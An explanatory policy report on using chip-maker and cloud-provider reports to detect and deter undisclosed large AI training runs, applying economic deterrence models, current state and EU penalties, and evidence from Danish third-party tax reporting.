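# Deterring undisclosed large AI training runs through reports from chip and cloud suppliers

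## What a large training run requires, and which suppliers know about it

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which work together for weeks or months at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Some laws impose duties on developers once a training run passes a certain size, and a developer may want to hide a run to avoid them. But it still needs chips, so the firms that make, sell or rent out the chips have information about the run even if the developer does not declare it. An authority could require those firms to report what they know.

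The usual measure of a run's size is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A *reporting threshold* is the amount of compute, chips or money above which a duty to report begins. An *undisclosed run* is a training run above such a threshold that the developer had a duty to declare but did not. A *supplier* is any firm that provides the means of training, from chip factories to cloud companies that rent out chips by the hour.

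Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists the kinds of rule that a government might want to enforce on training, and most of them suggest a motive for hiding a run. Having to obtain approval causes delay, which hurts a developer most in a race. Compulsory safety work may carry an upfront cost that a company would otherwise avoid, especially if it suspects its competitors of skipping the work. If the law forbids a run outright, a developer can carry it out only by hiding it. Even a rule that requires only reporting gives a developer a reason to hide, because the reports could leak and rivals would like to know how much compute it is using and when. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count leaks of such commercial and strategic information among the risks of regulating compute.

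Shavit treats the developer as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. A higher chance of discovery can deter such a developer, unlike an outright criminal, who may not care about appearances.

### The size of a run in chips, hours and dollars

Four quantities determine training compute:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

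A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Running 32,500 chips for those 2,160 hours uses about 70 million chip-hours.

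A developer could use fewer than 32,500 chips by training for longer, since the total chip-hours stay the same. A third as many chips, about 10,800, would finish in nine months, while twice as many would finish in 45 days. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. Using fewer bits in each operation also reduces the number of chips needed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. A developer trying to hide a run could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP with about 5,400 H100s by training in 8-bit arithmetic for nine months.

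At the H100's release price of $34,000, the 32,500 chips would cost $1.1 billion, excluding servers, networking and the building. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, gives a fuller figure. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per *H100-equivalent* (any AI chip's computing power expressed as a number of H100s), or $1.6 billion for the example run. A buyer today would probably choose newer chips and pay less for the same work, since performance per dollar has been rising by about 49% a year.

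Renting looks much cheaper. The index of H100 rental prices published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stands at $2.82 an hour, which gives a bill of $198 million. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, which gives a bill of $192 million to $248 million.

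Probably no one could rent 32,500 chips on those terms. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that when the firm asked providers for as few as 64 chips, half had none left, and that most large providers prefer contracts of at least a year. At the March 2026 one-year price of $2.35 per chip per hour, renting 32,500 H100s for a year costs about $670 million. That is still well under half the cost of building, so a developer that wanted a single secret run and no lasting fleet would have good reason to rent, which would involve a cloud provider.

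This is a modest run by the standards of late 2026. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI's projections imply about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have mostly not published figures for the big models of 2026, but *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same formula to Anthropic's Mythos. It assumes 200,000 H100s at 8-bit speed for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure and projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a model of 2028. Both estimates rest on guesses about how much hardware each company had, so only the order of magnitude deserves much trust. That order of magnitude fits the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training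 compute that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) records.

The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site could work on one job at 40% utilisation, it would finish the 10^26 example run in about two days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the example run would occupy about 0.2% of that stock.

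### Why compute is easier to count than data or algorithms

Training also needs data and algorithms, but an authority would have little to monitor there, since neither has to pass through a seller. A developer can copy a dataset without depriving anyone of it, and a better algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads until they write it down. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is different because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable (an owner can physically keep others from using a chip), and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

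Excludability matters least for finding a hidden run, since it concerns stopping a developer more than noticing one. Physical bulk matters a good deal. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so 32,500 of them need more than 30 megawatts before cooling, and somebody has to provide the building and the grid connection. Concentration matters even more, because it limits how many firms an authority would have to ask. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in those chips.

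No reporting rule can remove the limits of counting chips. As Shavit points out, the same hardware can train a beneficial model or a criminal one, and only the code and data differ. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to catch. Developers had also bought hundreds of thousands of chips before anyone proposed to track them. Shavit concedes that governments may be unable to locate some of these, in which case runs small enough to use only the missing chips could go undetected.

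### From the foundry to the cloud customer

Every step from chip design to cloud rental leaves ordinary commercial paperwork. A designer such as Nvidia, AMD or Google sends its design files to a foundry, the factory that makes the chips. TSMC is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips. Memory makers ship memory chips to TSMC, which packages them with the processor. The designer then sells the finished chips, often to a server maker that mounts several in one machine. The servers reach a data centre directly or through a distributor. A cloud provider may then rent them to the developer that trains on them.

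| Transaction | Records it typically leaves | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry makes chips for a designer | Orders and delivery counts for each type of chip | Foundry, designer |
| Designer sells to a server maker or large cloud company | Invoices, shipping papers, serial numbers | Designer, buyer |
| Server maker sells to a distributor or final buyer | Invoices, server configurations, delivery addresses, warranty records | Server maker, buyer |
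| Distributor ships to a data-centre owner | Invoices and, across a border, customs entries | Distributor, buyer, customs authorities of both countries |
| Data centre houses a tenant's machines | Lease, power allotment, electricity bills | Operator, tenant, electricity company |
| Cloud provider rents to a customer | Contract, payments, account details, chip-hours | Provider, customer |

Suppliers further along this chain know more about who uses the chips, but there are also more of them. TSMC can count almost all the chips, but its customer is the designer, and it has no reason to know which developer will end up with a given chip. A cloud provider deals directly with the developer but sees only its own part of the market. No single document links a wafer to the training run that uses its chips. A *chip registry* would trace chips as far as their owner. It is an official record of who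 holds which AI chips, which owners update whenever they sell, transfer or scrap them. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among their policy options.

Both parties to a sale keep records, so comparing the two sets can reveal a false entry. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. According to the analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

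The records a developer leaves depend on how it gets its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. Large rentals are hard to hide. When Anthropic filed to go public, it disclosed agreements to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). Those contracts leave records with SpaceXAI, Anthropic, their banks and the securities regulator.

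Google, by contrast, designs its own chips, called TPUs, buys them through partners such as Broadcom and runs many of them in its own data centres. When its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains on them, no outside cloud provider is involved. Broadcom, TSMC and the firms that build and power the sites hold most of the independent records of the chips. Supplier reports would therefore reveal much less about how Google uses its chips than about how Anthropic uses rented ones.

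When a developer rents computing capacity, the provider's records do not always name the developer. SemiAnalysis reports that large cloud companies commonly rent capacity from smaller providers and resell it to an AI laboratory, and that some renters have divided their clusters and sublet the parts. The firm that runs the machines may then know only the intermediary. A *know-your-customer* (KYC) duty, which requires a supplier to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer, addresses part of this.

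### How an authority can learn of a run

The simplest source is the developer's own declaration. It can include details no outsider could supply, such as the model's purpose, the data and the exact compute. But a developer hiding a run will leave it out. The UN board notes that the EU, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives that involve some self-reporting, but says self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

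Inspecting the developer gives much stronger evidence but is much more demanding. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check, partly by repeating stretches of the training, that the transcripts account for the snapshots. This requires changes to the chips and the developer's cooperation. It also fails if the developer owns chips the inspectors don't know about. Inspectors therefore need someone else's records of where the chips are, which is why Shavit adds monitoring of the supply chain.

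*Third-party reporting* means that the other party to a transaction, rather than the regulated party, reports it to the authority. The authority can then check suppliers' reports against the developer's declarations for discrepancies, which is called *matching*. The UN board outlines a stricter version in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider verifies the notification before granting access to the machines. The board likens this to airlines' duty to check passenger lists and banks' duty to verify identities. Nobody has to enter the developer's premises, and the supplier already keeps much of the information for its own business.

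However, sale and rental reports show how much computing a developer could do, not what it actually runs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of them to serve its products. The 32,500 chips in the example are less than 2% of that total. A new company that suddenly acquired that many chips would stand out in the sales records, but OpenAI could assign the same number to an undeclared run without buying or renting any more.

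## When hiding a run pays: the chance of being caught and the penalty

A developer that hides a run is gambling, and economists have had a standard way to analyse such gambles since the 1960s. The main quantity is the *detection probability*, p, which is the chance that an authority finds an undisclosed run and proves that the developer broke the rule. Supplier reports can deter a developer by raising p. How far p must rise depends on how much the developer would gain by hiding the run and how much it would lose if caught.

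### Two models of breaking a rule

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

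where Y is what the offence brings in, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts an amount of money into how much the person values it. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive.

Whether a higher chance of being caught or a larger penalty deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Suppose an offender faces a 5% chance of losing $1 billion. Doubling either the chance or the loss raises the average loss from $50 million to $100 million. Both changes deter a risk-neutral offender equally, because only the average matters to them. The larger loss deters a risk-averse offender more, while the higher chance deters one who likes risk more. Judges commonly told Becker's contemporaries that the chance of conviction mattered more than the sentence, and two early studies of seven felonies across US states mostly found the same. Becker inferred that offenders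 on the whole like risk.

In the model, catching people is expensive, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and impose very large fines. Becker thought this might explain the harsh punishments and low conviction rates of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but he also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict under such a system.

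In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied similar reasoning to tax evasion, in what the economist Matthew Rablen describes as a special case of Becker's analysis. A taxpayer has a true income W, which the tax collector cannot see, and declares an amount X. The tax rate is t. With probability p the authority discovers the undeclared part and charges a penalty rate π on it, which is higher than t. The taxpayer's expected utility is

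(1 − p) × U(W − tX) + p × U(W − tX − π(W − X))

A taxpayer pays the tax rate t for certain on each declared dollar. On each hidden dollar they pay pπ on average, where p is the chance of an audit and π is the penalty rate, so they will hide at least some income whenever pπ is less than t. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, hiding income pays unless the chance of an audit is at least one half. Tax authorities audit far fewer than half of taxpayers, yet most employees declare their wages, largely because their employers report them too, as shown by a Danish audit experiment described in the next section.

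A developer that declares a run but understates its compute is much like this taxpayer, who chooses how much to hide. Hiding a run entirely is closer to Becker's all-or-nothing offence.

### The break-even probability

The simplest approach for a company is to count in dollars and assume it is risk neutral. Let G be the company's gain from hiding the run instead of declaring it. Let k be the cost of concealment, such as setting up shell companies, paying middlemen extra for chips or training less efficiently across scattered sites. Let F be everything the company loses if the authority catches it, including fines, lost business and any of the gain it has to give up.

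A developer that escapes detection ends up with G − k. One that does not ends up with G − k − F. On average, hiding is worth

(1 − p)(G − k) + p(G − k − F) = G − k − pF

so hiding pays when **G > pF + k**. The break-even probability, above which it stops paying, is **(G − k)/F**.

An invented example shows how much depends on F. Suppose that hiding a run would gain a developer $400 million and that concealment costs $50 million. If discovery costs only $1 million, the break-even "probability" is 350, far above the maximum of 1, so the developer would hide the run even if it were certain to be caught. If discovery costs $1 billion, the break-even probability is 0.35, so a 40% chance of detection would deter the developer. F must be at least $350 million to deter at all, and at that level detection must be certain.

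Supplier reports could also raise k, the cost of concealment, because a developer might have to spread its purchases over many resellers and shell companies to stay out of the reports. If k rose to $150 million, the break-even chance of being caught at F = $1 billion would fall from 0.35 to 0.25, even if the authority got no better at finding runs.

It is easy to overestimate p, because noticing a discrepancy is only the first step toward a penalty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence* that the certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the authorities catch the offender, that they prosecute, that they win, and that the court then imposes a penalty. Suppose supplier records reveal a discrepancy for 60% of hidden runs, the authority pursues 80% of those discrepancies, and it proves its case in 70% of the investigations. Then p is about 34%, just too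 low to deter the developer in the example. Better supplier reports raise the first figure and may raise the last, but they don't help an authority with too few investigators pursue more discrepancies.

### Being caught during the run or after it

An authority that compares records every month has several chances to notice a run. If its chance of discovery is 5% each month, it finds a six-month run 1 − 0.95^6 = 26% of the time. Hiding would still pay with F at $1 billion, because deterrence then requires a 35% chance of discovery over the whole run, or about 7% each month.

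A developer hiding a run has a reason to train quickly, because the chance of being caught grows with each month of training. The 10^26 FLOP example run could take 90 days, or nine months on a third as many chips. If the authority has a 5% chance of finding the run each month, it finds the 90-day version 14% of the time and the nine-month version 37% of the time. But the monthly chance would probably be higher for the 90-day version, since an order for three times as many chips is easier to notice.

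The calculation also treats the monthly checks as independent, which overstates the authority's chance of catching a hidden run. A shell company that gets through the first comparison of records will probably get through the next five as well, so repeating the same check raises that chance by much less than the formula implies.

A developer loses far more if its hidden run is discovered during training than if it is discovered afterwards. Once training ends, the developer has the model's weights and can copy them. By the time it is caught, it may also have used the model to win customers or speed up its own research. A fine does not undo any of that, and an order to delete the weights is hard to enforce because nobody can easily show that no copy remains. If the authority intervenes during training, the developer gets none of these benefits and loses whatever it has spent on computing.

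Suppose the law forbids the run in the example altogether, so the developer earns its $400 million only by finishing. Suppose also that it has rented the chips for $198 million, as in the previous section, on a contract it cannot cancel. A stop order with a $1 million fine then costs the developer $599 million, and the break-even probability is 0.58. If the penalty is $1 billion, the stop order raises F to about $1.6 billion and lowers the break-even probability to 0.22. A 26% chance of discovery during the run is then enough to deter the developer, though it was not enough without the stop order. Supplier reports therefore need to arrive quickly, because a quarterly report may reach the authority only after a 90-day run is over.

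Late punishment also deters less because companies discount future costs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 billion penalty five years away is worth about $620 million today, so the break-even rises from 0.35 to 0.56.

### The evidence on certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught (p) has the same effect as doubling the penalty (F), but research on actual offenders gives much more support to raising p. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews the economics literature and finds considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last.

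The best studies of severity compare people who face different sentences but are otherwise alike, and Nagin describes several. Lee and McCrary used individual criminal histories from Florida to see whether offending drops at 18, when offenders move from juvenile courts to adult courts, which give heavier sentences. They found a tiny drop that they could not distinguish from chance. Using a national survey of young Americans, Hjalmarsson found that young men raised their estimate of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points when the law began treating them as adults, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. Raphael and Ludwig studied a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened armed felons with long federal sentences. They compared Richmond with cities that had similar earlier trends and found no apparent effect on gun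 homicides.

California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony can bring 25 years or more in prison, did deter some people. Helland and Tabarrok found that arrest rates were about 20% lower among offenders with two strikes than among offenders who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. But they estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented. A review for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, whose author reproduced many of these analyses, also found that making sentences harsher mostly deters little additional crime.

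Policing has larger and more consistent effects. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some crime hot spots and left others as they were. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Chalfin and McCrary studied US cities from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5%, with each crime weighted by its cost to society.

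To explain these results, Nagin argues that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops someone from attempting a crime. He finds little evidence that better investigation afterwards deters anyone. A cloud provider that has to check a customer before granting access to 30,000 chips is rather like a sentinel, while an authority that compares last year's sales records is more like a detective. If the analogy holds, the check before access should deter more, though no one has tested this with computing.

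The penalty still cannot be trivial. In a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of jail made people much more likely to pay, even when the stay would be short. Nagin concludes that the consequence need not be draconian but must be severe enough to matter. A $1 million loss is plainly too small to deter a developer who stands to gain $400 million.

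Severe penalties can also make offenders harder to catch. *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) compared US states over time and associated three-strikes laws with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. Its explanation is that a few criminals who feared the longer sentence killed victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. A developer could similarly destroy training logs or spend more on concealment. Raising the penalty, F, may therefore lower the chance of being caught, p.

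### Do companies behave like street criminals?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals, many of them young men committing crimes on impulse. Raskolnikov (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence*, criticises the whole literature for concentrating on street crime. The findings may not transfer to other kinds of crime. According to an account that Nagin cites, robbery rose sharply when the German army arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, but fraud changed less, apparently because visible policing had never done much to prevent it.

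Studies of companies give weaker results. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed 106 studies of how laws, punishments and inspections affect corporate offending. Laws had only a small deterrent effect. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and the result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect. These findings modestly support using supplier reports together with inspections and penalties, rather than expecting much from any of them alone.

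A large AI developer probably fits Becker's model better than a car thief does, because it plans a run months ahead, employs lawyers and can estimate G, k and F. It might therefore give more weight to the severity of the penalty than the crime studies suggest. A small tax simulation from 1978 offers some support for this. In it, Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg found that large fines reduced evasion more than frequent audits did.

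On the other hand, the decision to hide a run is made by executives, who may gain from a quick success and leave before the company is penalized. A developer that expects to go under unless it wins a race also has little reason to fear a large penalty. In Becker's terms, it behaves like someone who likes risk, so a higher chance of being caught (p) should deter it more than a larger penalty (F).

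Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that a large, well-advised company can take such a gamble for years. The company installed software in 11 million vehicles to reduce emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, recounts that Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them the truth. *Certified Safe* nevertheless rates hidden training as a "shallow", or readily solvable, problem because few data centres are large enough for it. That judgement relied partly on a US executive order requiring owners of large computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

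### When the formula breaks down

**Perceived probability.** A developer acts on its own estimate of p, the chance of being caught, which may be far from the true value. If an authority secretly matches suppliers' records against declarations, it may catch runs but will not deter any until developers hear about it. Publicity could have a large effect at first. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument by Durlauf and Nagin that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so when perceived risk is very low, even a small increase can change behaviour considerably. It is unclear whether corporate risk departments make the same mistake.

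An authority also cannot judge its success by counting the hidden runs it catches. Catching none may mean that developers are afraid to hide runs or that they hide them well.

**Fines that a company cannot pay.** A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a developer with $300 million in assets loses the same amount whether it is fined $1 billion or $100 billion, and neither fine deters it in the example. This limits Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous fines. A wealthy parent company could exploit the limit by creating a small subsidiary for a single hidden run, unless the law lets the authority pursue the parent too. The law could also require developers to deposit money or buy insurance before they train, but this works only for developers that come forward.

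**Governments.** No regulator can fine a foreign state, and a government can exempt its own projects. California's law, for example, exempts lawful activity of the federal government, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a state, G may be military advantage instead of profit, and F is whatever other states do in response, such as cutting off chip exports or starting a rival programme. Detection still matters because other governments need some evidence before they act. But a state can order its domestic suppliers not to file the reports that would expose it. Foreign chipmakers' reports about exports would be harder to suppress.

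### The penalties that developers face today

California's SB 53, the first US state law on frontier AI developers, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists the violations that trigger it: failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement the law prohibits, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. The maximum was once $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation.

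An earlier California bill, SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the size of the run. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the bill's maximum penalty as 10% of the compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a run with a $198 million rental bill, the maximums would have been about $20 million and $59 million. Even these penalties would not have deterred the developer in the example.

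New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalty clause, New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At those limits, the attorney general would have to prove 118 violations to bring F up to $350 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828* (2026) reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million, and that failing to file disclosures costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the Act also exempts accredited universities in New York that do academic research on AI models.

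The state laws have a more basic gap. The Future of Privacy Forum says SB 53's obligations mainly concern deployment, so a developer that trained a model in secret and kept it to itself might break few of them. The title of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) sums up the approach, which is to trust companies to disclose evidence and give government bodies the power to check it. The paper names Illinois as one of the states that followed California. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In the formula, audits mainly raise p, since an auditor may find a run that the developer left out of its disclosures.

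The EU's AI Act sets larger fines and comes closer to requiring developers to declare a run. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power under Article 101 to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

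A developer with a turnover of $10 billion faces a maximum fine of $300 million, which is too small to deter it in the example. The fine begins to deter only above a turnover of about $11.7 billion. At $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion and the break-even chance of being caught is 0.23. The EU rule could therefore be a serious deterrent for the largest technology companies, but it is weak against a new company with little revenue, which may also have the least to lose. These figures assume that the Act applies and that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally and outside the EU.

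F includes informal losses as well as formal fines. Nagin notes that for individuals, the informal consequences of arrest, such as lost reputation and standing, can be far worse than the legal ones. A developer exposed by an authority could lose government contracts, customers, staff and investors' trust. A company preparing to go public might also face lawsuits for misleading investors. In late 2026 these losses probably deter American developers more than the statutory penalties do. However, they are hard to estimate and depend on how much the public cares about the offence, and a missed filing may not cause much outrage.

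### Stop orders, chip supply and personal liability

Other sanctions can cost a developer much more than a fine of a few million dollars. The table applies the formula to several of them, keeping G at $400 million and k at $50 million. The figure for the loss from a year without new chips is invented.

| Consequence of discovery | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation in California | $1 million | None: even certain detection does not deter |
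| Maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York | $3 million | None |
| Maximum EU fine, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | None |
| Stop order during training, plus $1 million fine | $599 million | 0.58 |
| Maximum EU fine, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.23 |
| One year without new chips | $5 billion | 0.07 |

A stop order penalises a more serious offence more heavily, because the developer loses more when a more valuable run is stopped. It also works on a company that could not pay a fine. But it works only if the authority finds the run before it finishes, and the developer may switch to another site if the order covers only one data centre.

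Cutting off chips or cloud computing would badly hurt developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent most of their hardware. Suppliers would have to enforce the ban and would lose sales by doing so. A government may not dare to impose one, because it would also harm the developer's customers and might let a foreign rival take the lead. If developers think there is only a one-in-five chance that the government would carry out the ban, their expected loss from it falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, and the break-even chance of being caught rises back to 0.35. A shorter ban that developers expect the government to impose could deter them just as well.

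When executives are personally liable, deterrence depends on their own gains and losses, not just the company's. Suppose an executive expects a $10 million bonus from a hidden run. If the company pays any fine, the executive risks very little. If discovery instead brings a personal fine or prison term that the executive would pay $100 million to avoid, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter. Personal liability also solves the problem of companies that cannot pay their fines, at least when the punishment is prison. However, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* found too little data to tell whether legal measures deter individual offenders within companies.

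Liability could raise p as well. An engineer who risks prosecution has a reason to refuse to take part or to report the run, and a large run needs many engineers. But liability could also discourage reports from those already involved, who would incriminate themselves by speaking. Whistleblower protection makes reporting safer, but California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before it passed. An outside technician who services the machines may therefore know about a run but have less protection than the developer's own safety staff.

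## What third-party reporting did to tax evasion

Tax authorities have dealt with hidden activity for much longer than AI regulators, and in rich countries they rely heavily on third-party reporting. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid each person, so the authority does not have to rely on what that person declares. For most income, this brings the detection probability, p, close to 1. People still hide a good deal of the income that nobody else reports. Firms in Ecuador also found a way to pay hardly any more tax even after accepting accurate reports about themselves.

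### How matching works

Denmark has an unusually complete system, which Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, describe as it worked in the late 2000s:

1. By the end of January, employers, banks and other payers report the previous year's income to the tax agency, SKAT.
2. In mid-March, SKAT sends each taxpayer a return with these figures already filled in.
3. The taxpayer can change the figures until May 1. If they do nothing, the return counts as filed.
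4. A computer program checks the returns and flags suspicious ones by fixed rules.
5. A tax examiner looks at the flagged returns and decides which to audit.
6. If the audit finds undeclared income, the taxpayer pays the missing tax. Fines are rare, because examiners find it hard to tell fraud from honest mistakes.

Suppose an employer reports wages of 400,000 kroner and the employee changes the figure to 350,000 on the tax return. SKAT has both numbers, so the program can find the discrepancy without anyone visiting the employee or the employer. If the employee also leaves out 50,000 kroner earned in cash by repairing bicycles, the program has no report of that income to compare with the return.

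SKAT, the Danish tax agency, normally audits 4.2% of individual returns, but this rate is a poor guide to p, the probability that evasion is detected. It greatly understates the chance of being caught deleting wages from a return, because SKAT checks everyone's return against employers' reports. It probably overstates the chance of being caught hiding the bicycle money, because even an auditor may find no trace of cash.

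Kleven and colleagues add this difference to the Allingham–Sandmo model of tax evasion from the previous section. They let p depend on how much the taxpayer hides and express the penalty, θ, as a share of the evaded tax. For a risk-neutral taxpayer, evading one more dollar of tax has an expected cost, in dollars, of

p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε)

where ε is the percentage by which p rises when hidden income rises by 1%. Evading more pays as long as the result is below 1. If p is 5%, the penalty is 50% and p does not depend on the amount hidden (ε = 0), evading a dollar of tax costs only 7.5 cents on average. On those figures, everyone should cheat.

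Third-party reporting makes ε very large at the point where a person starts to hide income that someone else has reported. The bicycle repairer runs a small risk by hiding only the cash. Hiding wages as well would create a discrepancy with the employer's report and could lead to an audit that exposes the cash too. The model therefore predicts that people will hide much of the income that no third party reports, and nothing beyond it.

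### The Danish audit experiment

SKAT and the researchers tested this prediction on 25,020 employees and 17,764 self-employed people. SKAT randomly chose about half of them and thoroughly audited the returns they filed in 2007, without warning them or telling them about the study. It did not audit the others, even if their returns would normally have led to an audit. The audits used 21% of SKAT's auditing resources that year.

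The auditors found that people had hidden about 1.8% of their net income. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the remaining 5% accounted for 87% of the detected evasion.

These percentages come from the 2010 working paper. In the abstract of the version published in *Econometrica*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe the two rates only as "close to zero" and "substantial". The 37% figure overstates the contrast. It is a share of *net* self-reported income, which is small because losses and deductions nearly cancel out earnings. If only positive items count, the rate is about 80 times higher for self-reported income (15.8%) than for third-party-reported income (0.2%). The true difference may be larger, because auditors are most likely to miss income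 that leaves no records.

SKAT chose whom to audit at random, but third-party reporting wasn't randomly assigned, so people with cash income may be more willing to cheat than people with wages. Self-employment income offers a partial check, because third parties report about 11% of it, for example when a company reports what it paid a contractor. The self-employed hid 0.9% of that part and 11.6% of the rest, which suggests that the reporting mattered more than the kind of person. Social and economic characteristics such as sex, marital status, church membership and home ownership explained about 2% of the variation in whose returns the auditors corrected. The presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's own audit flags, explained about 17%.

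In the experiment's second year, people whom SKAT had audited raised their reported net income by an average of 2,554 kroner more than those it had not audited, and 91% of this increase was in self-reported income. Their third-party-reported income hardly changed, presumably because they already expected SKAT to notice any discrepancy in it.

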